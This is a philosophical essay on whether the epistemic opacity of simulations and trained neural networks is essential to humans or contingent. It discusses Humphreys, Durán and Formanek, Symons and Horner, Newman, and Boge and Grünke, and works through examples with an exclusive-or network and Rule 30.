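# Essential and contingent opacity in machine learning models, and what justifies trusting their outputs

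## What opacity is, and why it seems to threaten justified belief

Epistemic opacity is a term from the philosophy of science for a gap in what someone knows about how a process reaches its result. The debate over it started with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that simulation raises at least four new philosophical problems, in reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed it raises few or none. The first problem he listed is that no human can follow the computation from the model to the output. On his account, science before the 1940s could not automate the route from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it were hidden from people. Philosophers have since raised the same worry about machine learning. If nobody can follow how a program reached an answer, it is unclear what entitles anyone to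 believe the answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out step by step how a mathematical model approximately behaves. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, uses a British Met Office climate model as his example. Scientists supply equations and starting conditions, and a run may end in a number such as 0.44, which they read as a 0.44-metre rise in global sea level.

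The designers of a machine learning model choose the general form of a function but leave many of its numbers, called parameters, to be set by training. Training is an automatic search for parameter values that bring the function's outputs close to the right answers on a set of examples. The trained model is the function with the values found by the end of that search. The form discussed here is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes the result to the next layer. A network with more than one layer between input and output is called "deep".

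### A network with nothing left to find out

The smallest useful example has nine parameters. It computes exclusive-or, the function of two inputs (each 0 or 1) that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, use its general form to introduce neural networks, and the textbook notes *Deep feedforward networks* list values that make it work. With those values it comes to three lines:

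h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The nine parameters are the four weights from the inputs to the middle units (all 1), the two constants added at the middle units (0 and −1), the two weights from the middle units to the output (1 and −2) and the constant added at the output (0). There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can check the whole network by hand.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
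|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The middle units are also easy to interpret. The first counts how many inputs are on. The second is above zero only when both are on, and subtracting it twice from the count then gives zero. A reader who has gone through the table knows what the network computes, how it does so and why the answers are right.

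Training would have to find such values without anyone writing them in. It needs a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and repeats. In symbols, θ becomes θ − εg, where θ is the full set of parameters, g is the gradient and ε is the step size.

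Suppose that every value above is already in place except the last weight, which stands at −1 and not at −2. On the input (1, 1) the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, where it should be 0. With the squared error as the loss, the slope with respect to that weight is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to −1.2 and the output to 0.8, and if the other parameters stay fixed each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The other three inputs have no effect on this weight, since h2 is 0 for all of them. Real training moves every parameter at once, and it need not end on values as tidy as these, as the notes *Deep feedforward networks* point out. Many other settings compute the same function. (Triple the two weights into h1, divide its output weight by three, and nothing changes.)

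### A network that nobody can account for

Boge and Grünke also describe a case from particle physics, which Baldi and colleagues published in 2014. The task was to distinguish simulated particle collisions that involve a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from collisions that produce the same final particles without one. Physicists can combine the raw measurements into reconstructed masses, whose distributions should peak in different places under the two hypotheses. Baldi and colleagues trained shallow networks, with one middle layer, and deep networks, with five. They gave different networks the raw or nearly raw measurements, the reconstructed masses, or both. The networks trained on 2.6 million examples and were tested on 500,000 new events. Deep networks given only the raw measurements clearly outperformed shallow networks given both. Adding the masses improved the deep networks only slightly,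 and deep networks given the masses alone did worse.

So the deep networks extracted something from the raw data that was more useful for this task than what the shallow ones got from the physicists' own quantities. It is hard to say what that was. Boge and Grünke quote other physicists who complain that with such tools you "send in some data and out comes a number". This isn't due to secrecy, since the code that runs and trains such a network fixes every step in advance and anyone with access can read it. Boge and Grünke call this property algorithmic transparency. The weights can be read too. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this combination by calling neural networks "structurally transparent" black boxes.

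Two different obstacles can make a model hard to understand. The first is size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that someone competent to understand a model in principle may still fail in practice, because there are too many units, weights and connections to go through. Ordinary software has this problem too. Boge and Grünke put the simulation code for the ATLAS experiment at CERN at around a million lines, and perhaps a hundred million once a compiler has turned it into machine instructions. The second obstacle is that one mostly cannot say what the units in a large trained network stand for, as one can with h1 and h2 in the exclusive-or network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "prediction opacity" for this ignorance of which real-world patterns a trained function encodes, and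 "learning opacity" for not understanding how training produced the function. More patience would help with size, but it is much less clear that it would help with working out what the units stand for.

### Humphreys's definition

Humphreys ties opacity to a particular knower at a particular moment. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when some epistemically relevant element of the process is one that X does not know at t. Boge and Grünke put this into logical notation, which, without a clause about the agent's nature that they admit does no work at this point, reads:

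O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i ( R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) )

A process p is opaque to X at time t if and only if some information about p is relevant to X at t and X does not know it at t.

On this definition, a network is opaque only relative to a particular agent at a particular time. The exclusive-or network was opaque to most readers before they saw the table and is not opaque to them now. The definition also sets a low bar, since a single missing element is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's complaint that if not knowing some relevant detail makes a thing opaque, then we say nothing distinctive about a technology by calling it opaque. The way printers bind books is opaque to most people in this sense. For the cases that worry him, Humphreys has a stronger notion, essential opacity, where the agent's own nature makes the missing knowledge impossible.

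Humphreys's definition depends heavily on the phrase "epistemically relevant", but he says little about it beyond a footnote saying that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. His comparisons with mathematical proofs and scientific instruments suggest why he left the phrase loose. One mathematician may count a certain step of a proof as part of the theorem's justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know anything about what happens between input and display.

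Beisbart thinks this looseness is a serious fault. He first asks whether "knowing" an element means knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or that its result is correct. He then argues that we cannot conclude that the simulation is opaque, whether its elements are large or small. If they are large chunks of the computation, such as the state of the climate model at a given date, they are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know their outcomes. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters.

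Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, avoid Beisbart's dilemma by treating the computation as an argument from the inputs to the output, with the relevant elements as its steps. Knowing the steps means having access to them and being able to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. What counts as a step depends on the person. Someone who already understands the processor's basic circuits can take their workings as settled, so a program that only prints "hello world" is not opaque to that person, even in machine code. Longer programs soon become opaque because checking them would take more time than the person has. Beisbart accepts that this account avoids his dilemma, because no person can check all of a big simulation by hand, however it is divided into steps.

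This is an improvement for simulations, but it fits trained networks less well. If someone with unlimited patience checked every multiplication in the Higgs classifier, she would know that the score follows from the weights and the measurements, but not why that score is a sign of a Higgs boson. Beisbart makes a related point about simulations, that checking the steps shows at most that the outcome follows from the model's assumptions, not that the assumptions fit the world. A climate model's assumptions, though, are largely physics that someone wrote down and can defend. In the classifier, the weights take the place of those assumptions, and nobody has a comparable defence of the weights. For networks, then, the relevant elements probably have to include what the weights encode as well as the arithmetic done with them.

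### Justification, reliance and trust

A belief can be true by luck, so being true is not enough to make it justified. A justified belief meets the standards that apply to belief, and these partly concern how the person came to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who has good grounds for two claims that together entail a third, but believes the third because he wishes it were true. His belief in the third claim is unjustified despite those grounds.

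Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must be able to reach the things that justify her. Internalists hold that she must, at least on the most common version of the view, the one that matters for opacity. Justification then depends only on what she has access to by reflection, so that two people who are alike in that respect are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny this. The best-known externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism of 1979: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say anything about the process. (Goldman leaves the required share of truths vague, but it has to be well above half.)

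The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* starts with a case that internalists favour, Laurence BonJour's Norman. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. It leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expects us to say that this belief is unjustified, however reliable its source. Externalists favour Amia Srinivasan's counterexample, Nour, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist but cannot name anything he did to show it. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan says that Nour knows, and that her belief is justified. The two cases are similar in structure but invite different verdicts, which is a reason to be wary of relying heavily on either. Some mixed views count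 as externalist but require a suitable state of mind as well as a reliable process.

Someone who believes a classifier's score while knowing nothing about the classifier is in Norman's position. Internalism requires her to have access to reasons for her belief, but not to the network's computation, which would be a much stronger demand. A physicist can know, reflect on and cite the result of a test on 500,000 events. An internalist can accept that result as a reason, provided that the physicist has it and that it really does support the belief.

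Relying on an output, trusting it and believing it are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Richard Holton's account, on which to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which one can do while having doubts. Trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what. Annette Baier distinguishes the two by how we react to failure, since a friend who lets us down can betray us, whereas an alarm clock that breaks can only disappoint us. By that test nobody, strictly speaking, trusts a climate model or a classifier. When philosophers of simulation write about trust in results, they mostly mean justified belief in them, or reliance with good reason. The sceptical argument is about belief, which reliance doesn't require. An engineer may sensibly plan around a forecast that she doesn't quite believe if a mistake would do little harm or the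 alternatives are worse.

### The sceptical argument

Durán and Formanek see a line of sceptical thought behind the whole debate, and they compare it with an old problem in mathematics. Nobody can run through all the natural numbers, yet mathematicians claim to know things about every one of them. They do it with methods such as proof by induction, and then owe an account of why those methods are sound. Computations exceed human powers in a similar way, by having too many steps. Extended to trained networks, the argument runs:

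1. A person is justified in believing the output of a computation only if she can survey the process that produced it, that is, reach and check every relevant step.
2. No human being can survey the process behind most scientific simulations, or behind any large trained network.
3. So no human being is justified in believing the outputs of most simulations or of any large trained network.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so whoever wants to avoid it has to give one of them up.

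Julian Newman denies the second premise. According to Durán and Formanek, he holds that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering and that programs built from well-designed modules avoid it. Researchers who hope to reverse-engineer trained networks are also betting that this premise is false, at least if surveying a network can mean examining units larger and more meaningful than single multiplications. Boge and Grünke only qualify the premise. They grant that people cannot go through all the steps, but attribute this to human limits, since a vastly faster reasoner could.

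Humphreys holds the second premise in its strongest form. He also describes computers as epistemic authorities superior to human beings, which suggests that people can be justified in believing their outputs. So he presumably rejects the first premise, though Durán and Formanek object that he offers nothing to replace it. They propose computational reliabilism, the view that a computation's reliability can justify belief in its results without any survey of its steps. Others reject the first premise on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms argue that scientists may rely on simulations, as they may on computer-assisted mathematical proofs, because a chain of warrants connects the output to the experts, methods and mathematics behind it. Some of those warrants are entitlements, which need no supporting evidence. The encyclopedia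 attributes a related view to Beisbart, that people may trust simulations on the assumption that they work, as they trust their senses or the word of others.

John Symons and Alvarado reject the appeal to entitlement, and the encyclopedia lists them among those who think that simulations do not currently deserve trust. That puts them closest to accepting the conclusion, but they need not accept the first premise as it stands. Alvarado holds that judging whether a technical device is reliable requires knowing something about where its errors come from and how it fails, which is less than a full survey.

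## The view that opacity is essential for human beings

The sceptical argument depends on the premise that no human being can survey the process behind a large computation. Humphreys gives the strongest reason for accepting it. He holds that the obstacle lies in what human beings are like, so better documentation or training would not remove it. On his definition, a process is essentially opaque to an agent X if and only if it is impossible, given X's nature, for X to know all of the epistemically relevant elements. In the notation given earlier for ordinary opacity, this comes to

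E(p, X) ↔ ¬◇X ∀i ( R(i, X) → K(X, i) )

where ◇X means "it is possible, given the nature of X, that". The time t has dropped out. Someone who finds a process merely opaque may learn the missing elements by next week, but waiting does nothing about essential opacity.

Humphreys contrasts simulations with mathematical proofs, a comparison Durán (2025) explains in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Mathematicians can and often do survey their proofs, and doing so justifies them in accepting the result. Some proofs are so long that several people have to divide the work, and then no one person understands the whole. Humphreys grants that this resembles a simulation but thinks the sources of the opacity are very different. Somebody has checked each part of the divided proof, whereas no group of people could do the same for most simulations. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software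 Intensive Science*, put the pace of modern computing at 10^9 to 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. If eight billion people each checked one operation a second without rest, they would need about four years to check one second's work by the fastest machines in that range.

Humphreys concludes from this that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", whereas theories of knowledge from Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn have been theories of human knowledge. He sets aside fully automated science and discusses what he calls the hybrid scenario, where machines do part of the work and people still have to read and use the results. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

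But a computer is not an authority just because nobody can survey its computation, since a process that nobody can follow may also be a bad one. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study by Les Hatton of about 15 scientific software systems, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were accurate to at most one significant digit. Humphreys needs a further reason to think that the computer's results are better than ours, and opacity makes that reason harder to find.

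### A computation slowed down

In 2004, five years before he introduced the word "essential", Humphreys made a remark that seems to conflict with the view that opacity is essential for human beings. In the passage, which Durán quotes, he wrote that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step, even if there were no quicker way to reach its result. He concluded that the need for speed is "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area". Since people cannot avoid that need, he thought they should stop insisting on transparency in computational science.

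If slowing a computation down makes it transparent, then no single step is beyond human understanding, and the only difficulty is that there are too many steps for the time a person has. At an illustrative rate of one step a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years without sleep, and a trillion would take about 32,000 years. A very determined person might survey the shorter computation in a working life, but nobody could survey the longer one, even if its steps were just as easy.

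Humphreys points out that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes a million years to run. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, builds this time limit into his definition of opacity as the inability to follow the steps of a computation in time for whoever has to decide. He leaves open whether the inability comes from physical reality or just from a judgement that checking would take too many resources. His notion is much weaker than essential opacity, because an inquiry two years later may be able to check a computation that a doctor had no time to check before treating a patient.

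"Essential" must therefore mean that people are too slow and short-lived to get through the steps, not that the steps are incomprehensible. Humphreys defends this use of human limits by distinguishing what is possible in principle from what is possible in practice. He calls it a philosophical fantasy to say, as Manfred Stöckler had, that one could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. He accepts arguments about what is possible in principle when they show that some knowledge is out of reach even in principle, but he thinks they mislead when they credit scientists with abilities that no scientist has. He also mentions that people worked out the first versions of Thomas Schelling's segregation models and John Conway's Game of Life by hand. A kind of computation that people can follow when it is small, then, can be essentially opaque when it is large.

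One of Humphreys's replies to Frigg and Reiss makes the word "essential" harder to defend. They had asked what would change if mathematicians found functions that solved equations which scientists can now only simulate. Humphreys answered that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. But new mathematics would not change human nature, which suggests that human nature had not made the knowledge impossible. The best answer is probably that the formula would be a different process leading to the same result, and people would still be unable to survey the old simulation. That is consistent, but it means that essential opacity belongs only to one way of answering a question, and people may some day find a transparent way.

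### Which kind of impossibility

Durán and Formanek set two conditions for knowing the steps, access and surveyability. Access can fail because the machine discards the steps too fast, and surveyability can fail even when someone has a complete record. They then go through the senses that "impossible" could have in the definition, to work out exactly which kind of impossibility is meant.

Philosophers of knowledge often count anything that involves no contradiction as possible. On this logical reading, almost nothing is essentially opaque to human beings, since a human being who checks a trillion steps involves no contradiction. On a metaphysical reading, what is possible for human beings would depend on what their essence rules out. Durán and Formanek object that philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle, so someone would have to stipulate which processes count as essentially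 opaque. They also have doubts about a physical reading, because it requires choosing a physical theory, and Newtonian and relativistic physics allow different things. A reviewer objected that what is physically possible does not depend on which theory we adopt. Durán and Formanek agreed, but replied that we have no access to physical possibilities except through some theory.

They settle on what they call a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if people cannot justify its relevant elements given finite time, space and mental capacities. This fits Humphreys's emphasis on practice, and it is clearly the reading that makes the sceptical argument interesting. It is vague, however, because a checker with enough patience could survey any computation that stops. The definition excludes something only once we say how much time the checker has. The boundary is different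 for an afternoon, the length of a research grant and a lifetime, and they leave the choice to depend on the agent.

Their wording also needs a small change to fit trained networks. They call a process opaque when the agent "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps, which, taken literally, requires both failures. Someone with a full log of a network's arithmetic has access to every step, so the network would not be opaque to her even if the log would take centuries to read. Their discussion makes it fairly clear that either failure should be enough.

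In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif accepts that essential opacity depends on the agent and does not see this as a problem. On his view, opacity is essential exactly to the extent that an agent has no realistic way to overcome a set of real-world constraints, so it is not a fixed property of the process and need not hold in every possible world. This seems to be the most defensible version of Humphreys's position, but it somewhat weakens the word "essential", because what is realistic changes. If a tool let someone check a million steps as a single unit, some processes would stop being essentially opaque even though nobody's brain had changed.

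### Counting the paths through a program

The arithmetic so far concerned a single run. Symons and Horner are interested in the program as a whole, including everything it might do on other inputs. Most programs contain conditional statements, which send the computation one way if something holds and another way if it doesn't. A path is one route through all of these choices. Each independent two-way choice doubles the number of paths, so a program of M lines with one such choice every N lines has about

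2^(M/N) paths.

Symons and Horner estimate that real software has about one choice in every ten lines. A program of 1,000 lines then has 100 choices and 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, paths. At one path a second, testing them all would take about 4 × 10^22 years, trillions of times the age of the universe. Much scientific software has more than 50,000 lines, and the number of paths through a program of that length has over 1,500 digits.

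They conclude that scientists cannot in general know how errors are distributed in software of more than about 300 lines. (They put 2^30 at roughly 10^8, but it is about 10^9. Testing that many paths at one a second would take 34 years, so their limit of five to ten years would allow only about 280 lines. The argument does not depend on the exact figure.) Faster testing would not help much, since a machine that tested 10^18 paths a second would still need about 40,000 years for the 1,000-line program. So this limit, unlike the one on reading a log, applies to anything that has to go through the paths at a finite speed, not just to human beings.

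This limit applies to exhaustive testing, but people can learn about a program in other ways. If a program makes 100 independent choices, each of which adds 0 or 1 to a running total, it has 2^100 paths (about 10^30), but anyone can see without testing any of them that the total will be between 0 and 100. A program's structure can also reduce the number of tests needed. If the 100 choices fall into ten modules of ten, and the modules affect each other only in ways that the testers already understand, ten sets of 1,024 tests can replace the 10^30. Such reductions make Newman's claim about well-designed software plausible. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because engineers deliberately hide the inside of a module from the people who use it.

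Symons and Horner consider several ways of avoiding exhaustive tests. Engineers can use one program to test another, but then they have to test the first program too. They can also use model checking, which automatically checks that a model satisfies certain logical formulas. But someone must first show that the software behaves like the model, which Symons and Horner say generally takes as long as testing every path. They add that there is no accepted method for producing correct software. These replies show that no general procedure covers all programs, but a scientist usually wants to know about a particular program, which people may still be able to check.

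Their case against statistical sampling is weaker. They argue that the sample needed to assess a hypothesis about the errors grows exponentially with the number of paths. That may be so for some hypotheses about how errors are spread over the paths. But we can estimate how often a program errs on a given kind of input by drawing such inputs at random, and the precision of that estimate depends on the sample size, not the number of paths. A test on 500,000 independent events, as in the Higgs case, estimates the rate of wrong classifications to within about 0.14 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the network is. The test gives little information about rare paths or unfamiliar inputs, which are sometimes what matters. Symons and Horner give the example of a pacemaker that might cause fibrillation if its software entered an untested path. They say that typical pacemaker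 software is designed to have very few paths for this reason.

### Readable steps and no known shortcut

A computation may contain no obscure step at all and still offer no quick way to its result. Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility: nobody can find out what the process will do with substantially less work than running it. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1. To get a cell's next value, take two facts: whether its left neighbour is 1, and whether at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. The new value is 1 if exactly one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. In symbols,

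new cell = left XOR (cell OR right)

where XOR is the exclusive-or function from the nine-parameter network. Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, the pattern grows like this:

| Row | Cells | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

A child could continue the table, but filling it in as far as row n takes n² + 2n applications of the rule. At one application a second, reaching row 1,000 would take under twelve days and reaching row 1,000,000 about 32,000 years. For the similar Rule 90, where the new cell is left XOR right, one can work out the centre cell of row 1,000,000 without computing the rows before it. The pattern starts and stays symmetric, so the two neighbours of the centre cell are always equal, and the centre cell is 0 in every row after the first. Rule 30 has no such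 symmetry. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding its nth centre cell must take an amount of work at least proportional to n, which was then an open question. Rule 30 therefore illustrates irreducibility but is not a proven case of it.

Irreducibility is a property of the computation, so if Rule 30 is irreducible, even a much faster reasoner would have to work through it step by step. But she would do so, and would then know every step. Irreducibility therefore makes a process opaque only to agents too slow to run through it, as Humphreys's remark about slowing down implies. It does add to his case by ruling out the possibility, which Frigg and Reiss imagined, that a new formula will replace the simulation. Showing that a given trained network is irreducible in this sense would take a separate argument, which would have to draw on complexity results about networks and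 not just on their size.

A person who followed Rule 30 to row 1,000 might still feel that she didn't know why its centre cell had the value it did, beyond the fact that the steps led there. Beisbart defines the opacity of a simulation as the difficulty people have in knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise, which involves more than the number of steps. Humphreys himself quotes a similar point from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody reading it would recognise turbulence or temperature. Slowing the tape down wouldn't help, so the 2004 diagnosis, which attributed all of the opacity to speed, was too simple even for simulations.

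### Opacity that agents' limits do not explain

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that limitations of the agent cannot explain every case of opacity. Previous accounts have all relied partly on such limitations, citing people's lack of technical skill, their failure to follow good practice or, in Humphreys's account, their nature. According to Alvarado, some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from any such limitation nor responds to changes in it. He calls these instances of opacity agent-neutral and agent-independent.

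Path complexity looks like a good candidate for such a case. A first-year student and the best engineer at CERN are equally unable to test 10^30 paths, even with a computer a thousand times faster. To explain why nobody knows how the program behaves on all of its paths, it makes sense to cite its 100 branches rather than anyone's lack of training. Alvarado is right that an account listing only human failings would leave out the more informative part of the explanation.

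The number of paths explains the ignorance only together with a limit on how fast agents can test them, so agents' limits still play a role. An agent who could test 10^30 paths in an afternoon would know how the program behaves on each of them. Every physically possible agent may share that limit, but it is still a limit of agents. To remove the agent from the explanation, Alvarado would need opacity that remains whatever powers the agent has. Boge and Grünke call this fundamental opacity, and branching alone does not produce it.

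Humphreys's definition also poses a difficulty for Alvarado, because it implies that a process cannot be opaque without being opaque to someone. Alvarado can say that a process is opaque to everyone for the same reason, or he can define opacity differently. He may well prefer the second option, since he complains that the usual definition makes almost every technology opaque.

### Representations that nobody can read

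Humphreys's later work on neural networks shifts the focus from the number of steps to the network's internal representations. The phrase "representational opacity" is in the title of Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (the first author is Rafael Alvarado, not Ramón). Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains the idea as Humphreys developed it in 2020 and 2021. People choose a network's hardware and general architecture, but the machine constructs the details of its internal representations. These representations are implicit, meaning that a reader needs some inference or transformation to find out what they refer to, and often nobody knows the right one. They are also distributed, in that many units help represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features.

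The exclusive-or network can illustrate both properties. Its middle units were easy to read, since h1 counted the inputs that were on and h2 was above zero only when both were. If we add two more units after them, a = h1 + h2 and b = h1 + 2·h2, and let the output be y = 4a − 3b, the network still computes exclusive-or. For the inputs (1, 1), for example, a is 3 and b is 4, so y is 0. But neither a nor b stands for "both inputs are on". That information is in the difference b − a, which is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs. Someone who knows to take this difference can read the information off at once, but anyone else has to search for it. In a large network, the search would cover an enormous number of combinations, perhaps for a feature that the searcher has no word for.

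Slowing the network down would not help her, so this opacity differs from the kind described in 2004. It is also not obviously a limit of human nature, since in the small case she lacks only a method, and finding one removes the obstacle. Ratti quotes Alvarado and Humphreys as asking whether some representations are "permanently unknowable", and Humphreys as suggesting that networks may pick up aspects of reality that humans are perhaps "not even able to interpret". Humphreys raises these as possibilities. To call representational opacity essential in his own sense, he would need to rule out better methods and new concepts, which scientists have often had to invent for patterns they first knew only as regularities.

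Greif argues that the obstacle lies in computation itself. Because a digital computer can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, those operations bear no particular resemblance to whatever the model is about. A single addition in a computer model represents nothing, unlike a brush stroke in a painting, which may represent something. The meaning comes only from someone interpreting the output. This is right about additions, but scientists give meanings to the quantities that a climate program adds, such as the temperature at a certain place. The units of a trained network mostly lack such assigned meanings, so the universality of computers can't explain why networks are harder to interpret than simulations.

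Ratti objects instead that representational opacity hinders some scientific aims and not others. Biologists who want to explain a cancer by its mechanism need to match the parts of a model with genes, proteins and their interactions, and he argues that they cannot do this with the best-performing machine learning models. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what its units represent. This weakens Humphreys's claim that such models push scientists out of the centre, but it leaves open whether the opacity is essential. Ratti thinks the mechanistic explanation fails largely because good models use very many features, and people find a mechanism harder to grasp the more parts it has. This is again a human limit, but on how much someone can hold in mind at once rather than on how many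 steps she can check in a lifetime.

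## The view that opacity is contingent or a matter of degree

Humphreys traces the opacity of large computations to human limits. Newman (2015) instead blames software developers, arguing in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that when simulation software is opaque, its developers have failed to use known methods for keeping programs understandable.

### Opacity as bad engineering

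Newman is replying partly to Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who argued in 2010 that when a climate model fails to match the data, nobody can tell which part is at fault, so scientists have to accept or reject the whole model. They gave three reasons. The modules for different parts of the climate interact constantly, so they have no clean boundaries. Programmers add "kludges", which are inelegant patches that nobody fully understands. New models also inherit hard-to-change features from old ones. Newman thinks that none of this is inherent to modelling complex systems, and that established engineering practice can prevent it.

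His evidence comes from studies of other large programs. Li and colleagues examined the defects in a long-lived system that had gone through several releases. Defects that spanned more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and they were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. So the way developers divide a program affects how easily people can find its faults. Newman also uses the engineers' idea of technical debt, in which a shortcut that gets a program working early leads to more errors and maintenance later. He counts opacity among these consequences, and he thinks it perverse to treat the results of a badly designed program as having superior authority.

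He concedes that nobody can check every path through a large program, but says nobody needs to if the program is well designed. The software of the ATLAS experiment makes this plausible. Someone who carefully read 100 lines an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish its roughly one million lines in five years, though the compiled version would take 500. Boge and Grünke report that about 250,000 of the lines belong to a framework specific to ATLAS simulations, with some 70,000 lines of comments. The developers test the components separately and together, and run some of the tests daily. Boge and Grünke admit that the documentation is often sloppy, but they conclude that physicists understand these simulations fairly well, partly because other physicists wrote each piece of code deliberately, starting from some model of the physics.

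An obvious reply is that good engineering hides information too. *On Abstraction, Information Hiding and Crosscutting Modularity*, a set of slides by Mezini, gives David Parnas's rule that modular programs should hide whatever is likely to change. Other parts of the program then deal with a module only through its interface, which fixes what the module accepts and returns. A developer who takes Newman's advice therefore builds a program whose users mostly don't know how its modules work inside. Scientists also build on libraries that other people wrote, and Boge and Grünke report that Andreas Kaminski and colleagues count this among the social sources of opacity.

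Newman's best answer is probably that the information is hidden from the rest of the program and not from people. A blog post by the software company Lattix, *Encapsulation and open source*, describes current practice this way. Anyone with access to the code can still open a module and read it, so they can remedy their ignorance of it. Hidden modules count against Newman only if someone reading the code has to know every step inside every module. If it is enough to know that each module does what its interface specifies, they can check this by reading and testing the modules one at a time, and hiding the details makes that easier.

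Newman wrote about simulations, and his argument doesn't extend very far into machine learning. Engineers can write a network's training code in tidy, well-documented modules, but training sets the weights, and nobody has divided those weights into parts with known functions. The physicists' Higgs classifier would be just as hard to interpret if its code were very well written.

### What Laplace's demon would know

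Boge and Grünke ask whether any being could know the missing elements. They define three notions of opacity. The first is ordinary opacity, defined earlier, in which an agent X lacks some relevant piece of information i about a process p at a time t.

The process is essentially opaque to X if X, having the nature n, lacks some such piece at all times:

Oe(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i ( N(X, t) = n → R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) )

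It is fundamentally opaque if the same holds for every agent, whatever its nature:

Of(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i ( N(X, t) = n → R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) )

Here N(X, t) = n means that X has nature n at t, and R and K stand for relevance and knowledge, as before.

These formulas replace Humphreys's "impossible" with "never", on the grounds that what is impossible never happens. But many possible things never happen either. Someone who never looks at the exclusive-or table will never know how that network works, so the first formula makes the network essentially opaque to her. The second has a similar problem if X ranges only over agents that actually exist. If none of them ever works through a full ATLAS simulation, the formula makes the simulation fundamentally opaque, which is the opposite of what Boge and Grünke conclude. They need X to range over possible agents, and their test case suggests that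 they intend this.

Boge and Grünke use Laplace's demon to test whether opacity is contingent. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence so vast that nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Boge and Grünke need only a more modest demon, which knows an algorithm's starting conditions, computes vastly faster than any human and can analyse the errors that hardware and software introduce. They treat it as a human reasoner with far greater powers, not as something supernatural, because Laplace thought that human astronomy gave a feeble idea of his demon. The demon can work through any process that someone has written down as an algorithm. Any opacity that remains for us then depends on our nature, and Boge and Grünke call it contingent.

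For contrast, they offer a possible example of fundamental opacity from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which an elementary particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

Neither a hundred million lines of compiled code nor a trained network would be an obstacle to the demon. The deep networks in the Higgs study had five hidden layers of 300 units each. A path through these layers includes one unit from each, so there are 300^5, or about 2.4 × 10^12, paths. Boge and Grünke think it hardly conceivable that a simple algorithm would let a person track the flow of information through so many paths.

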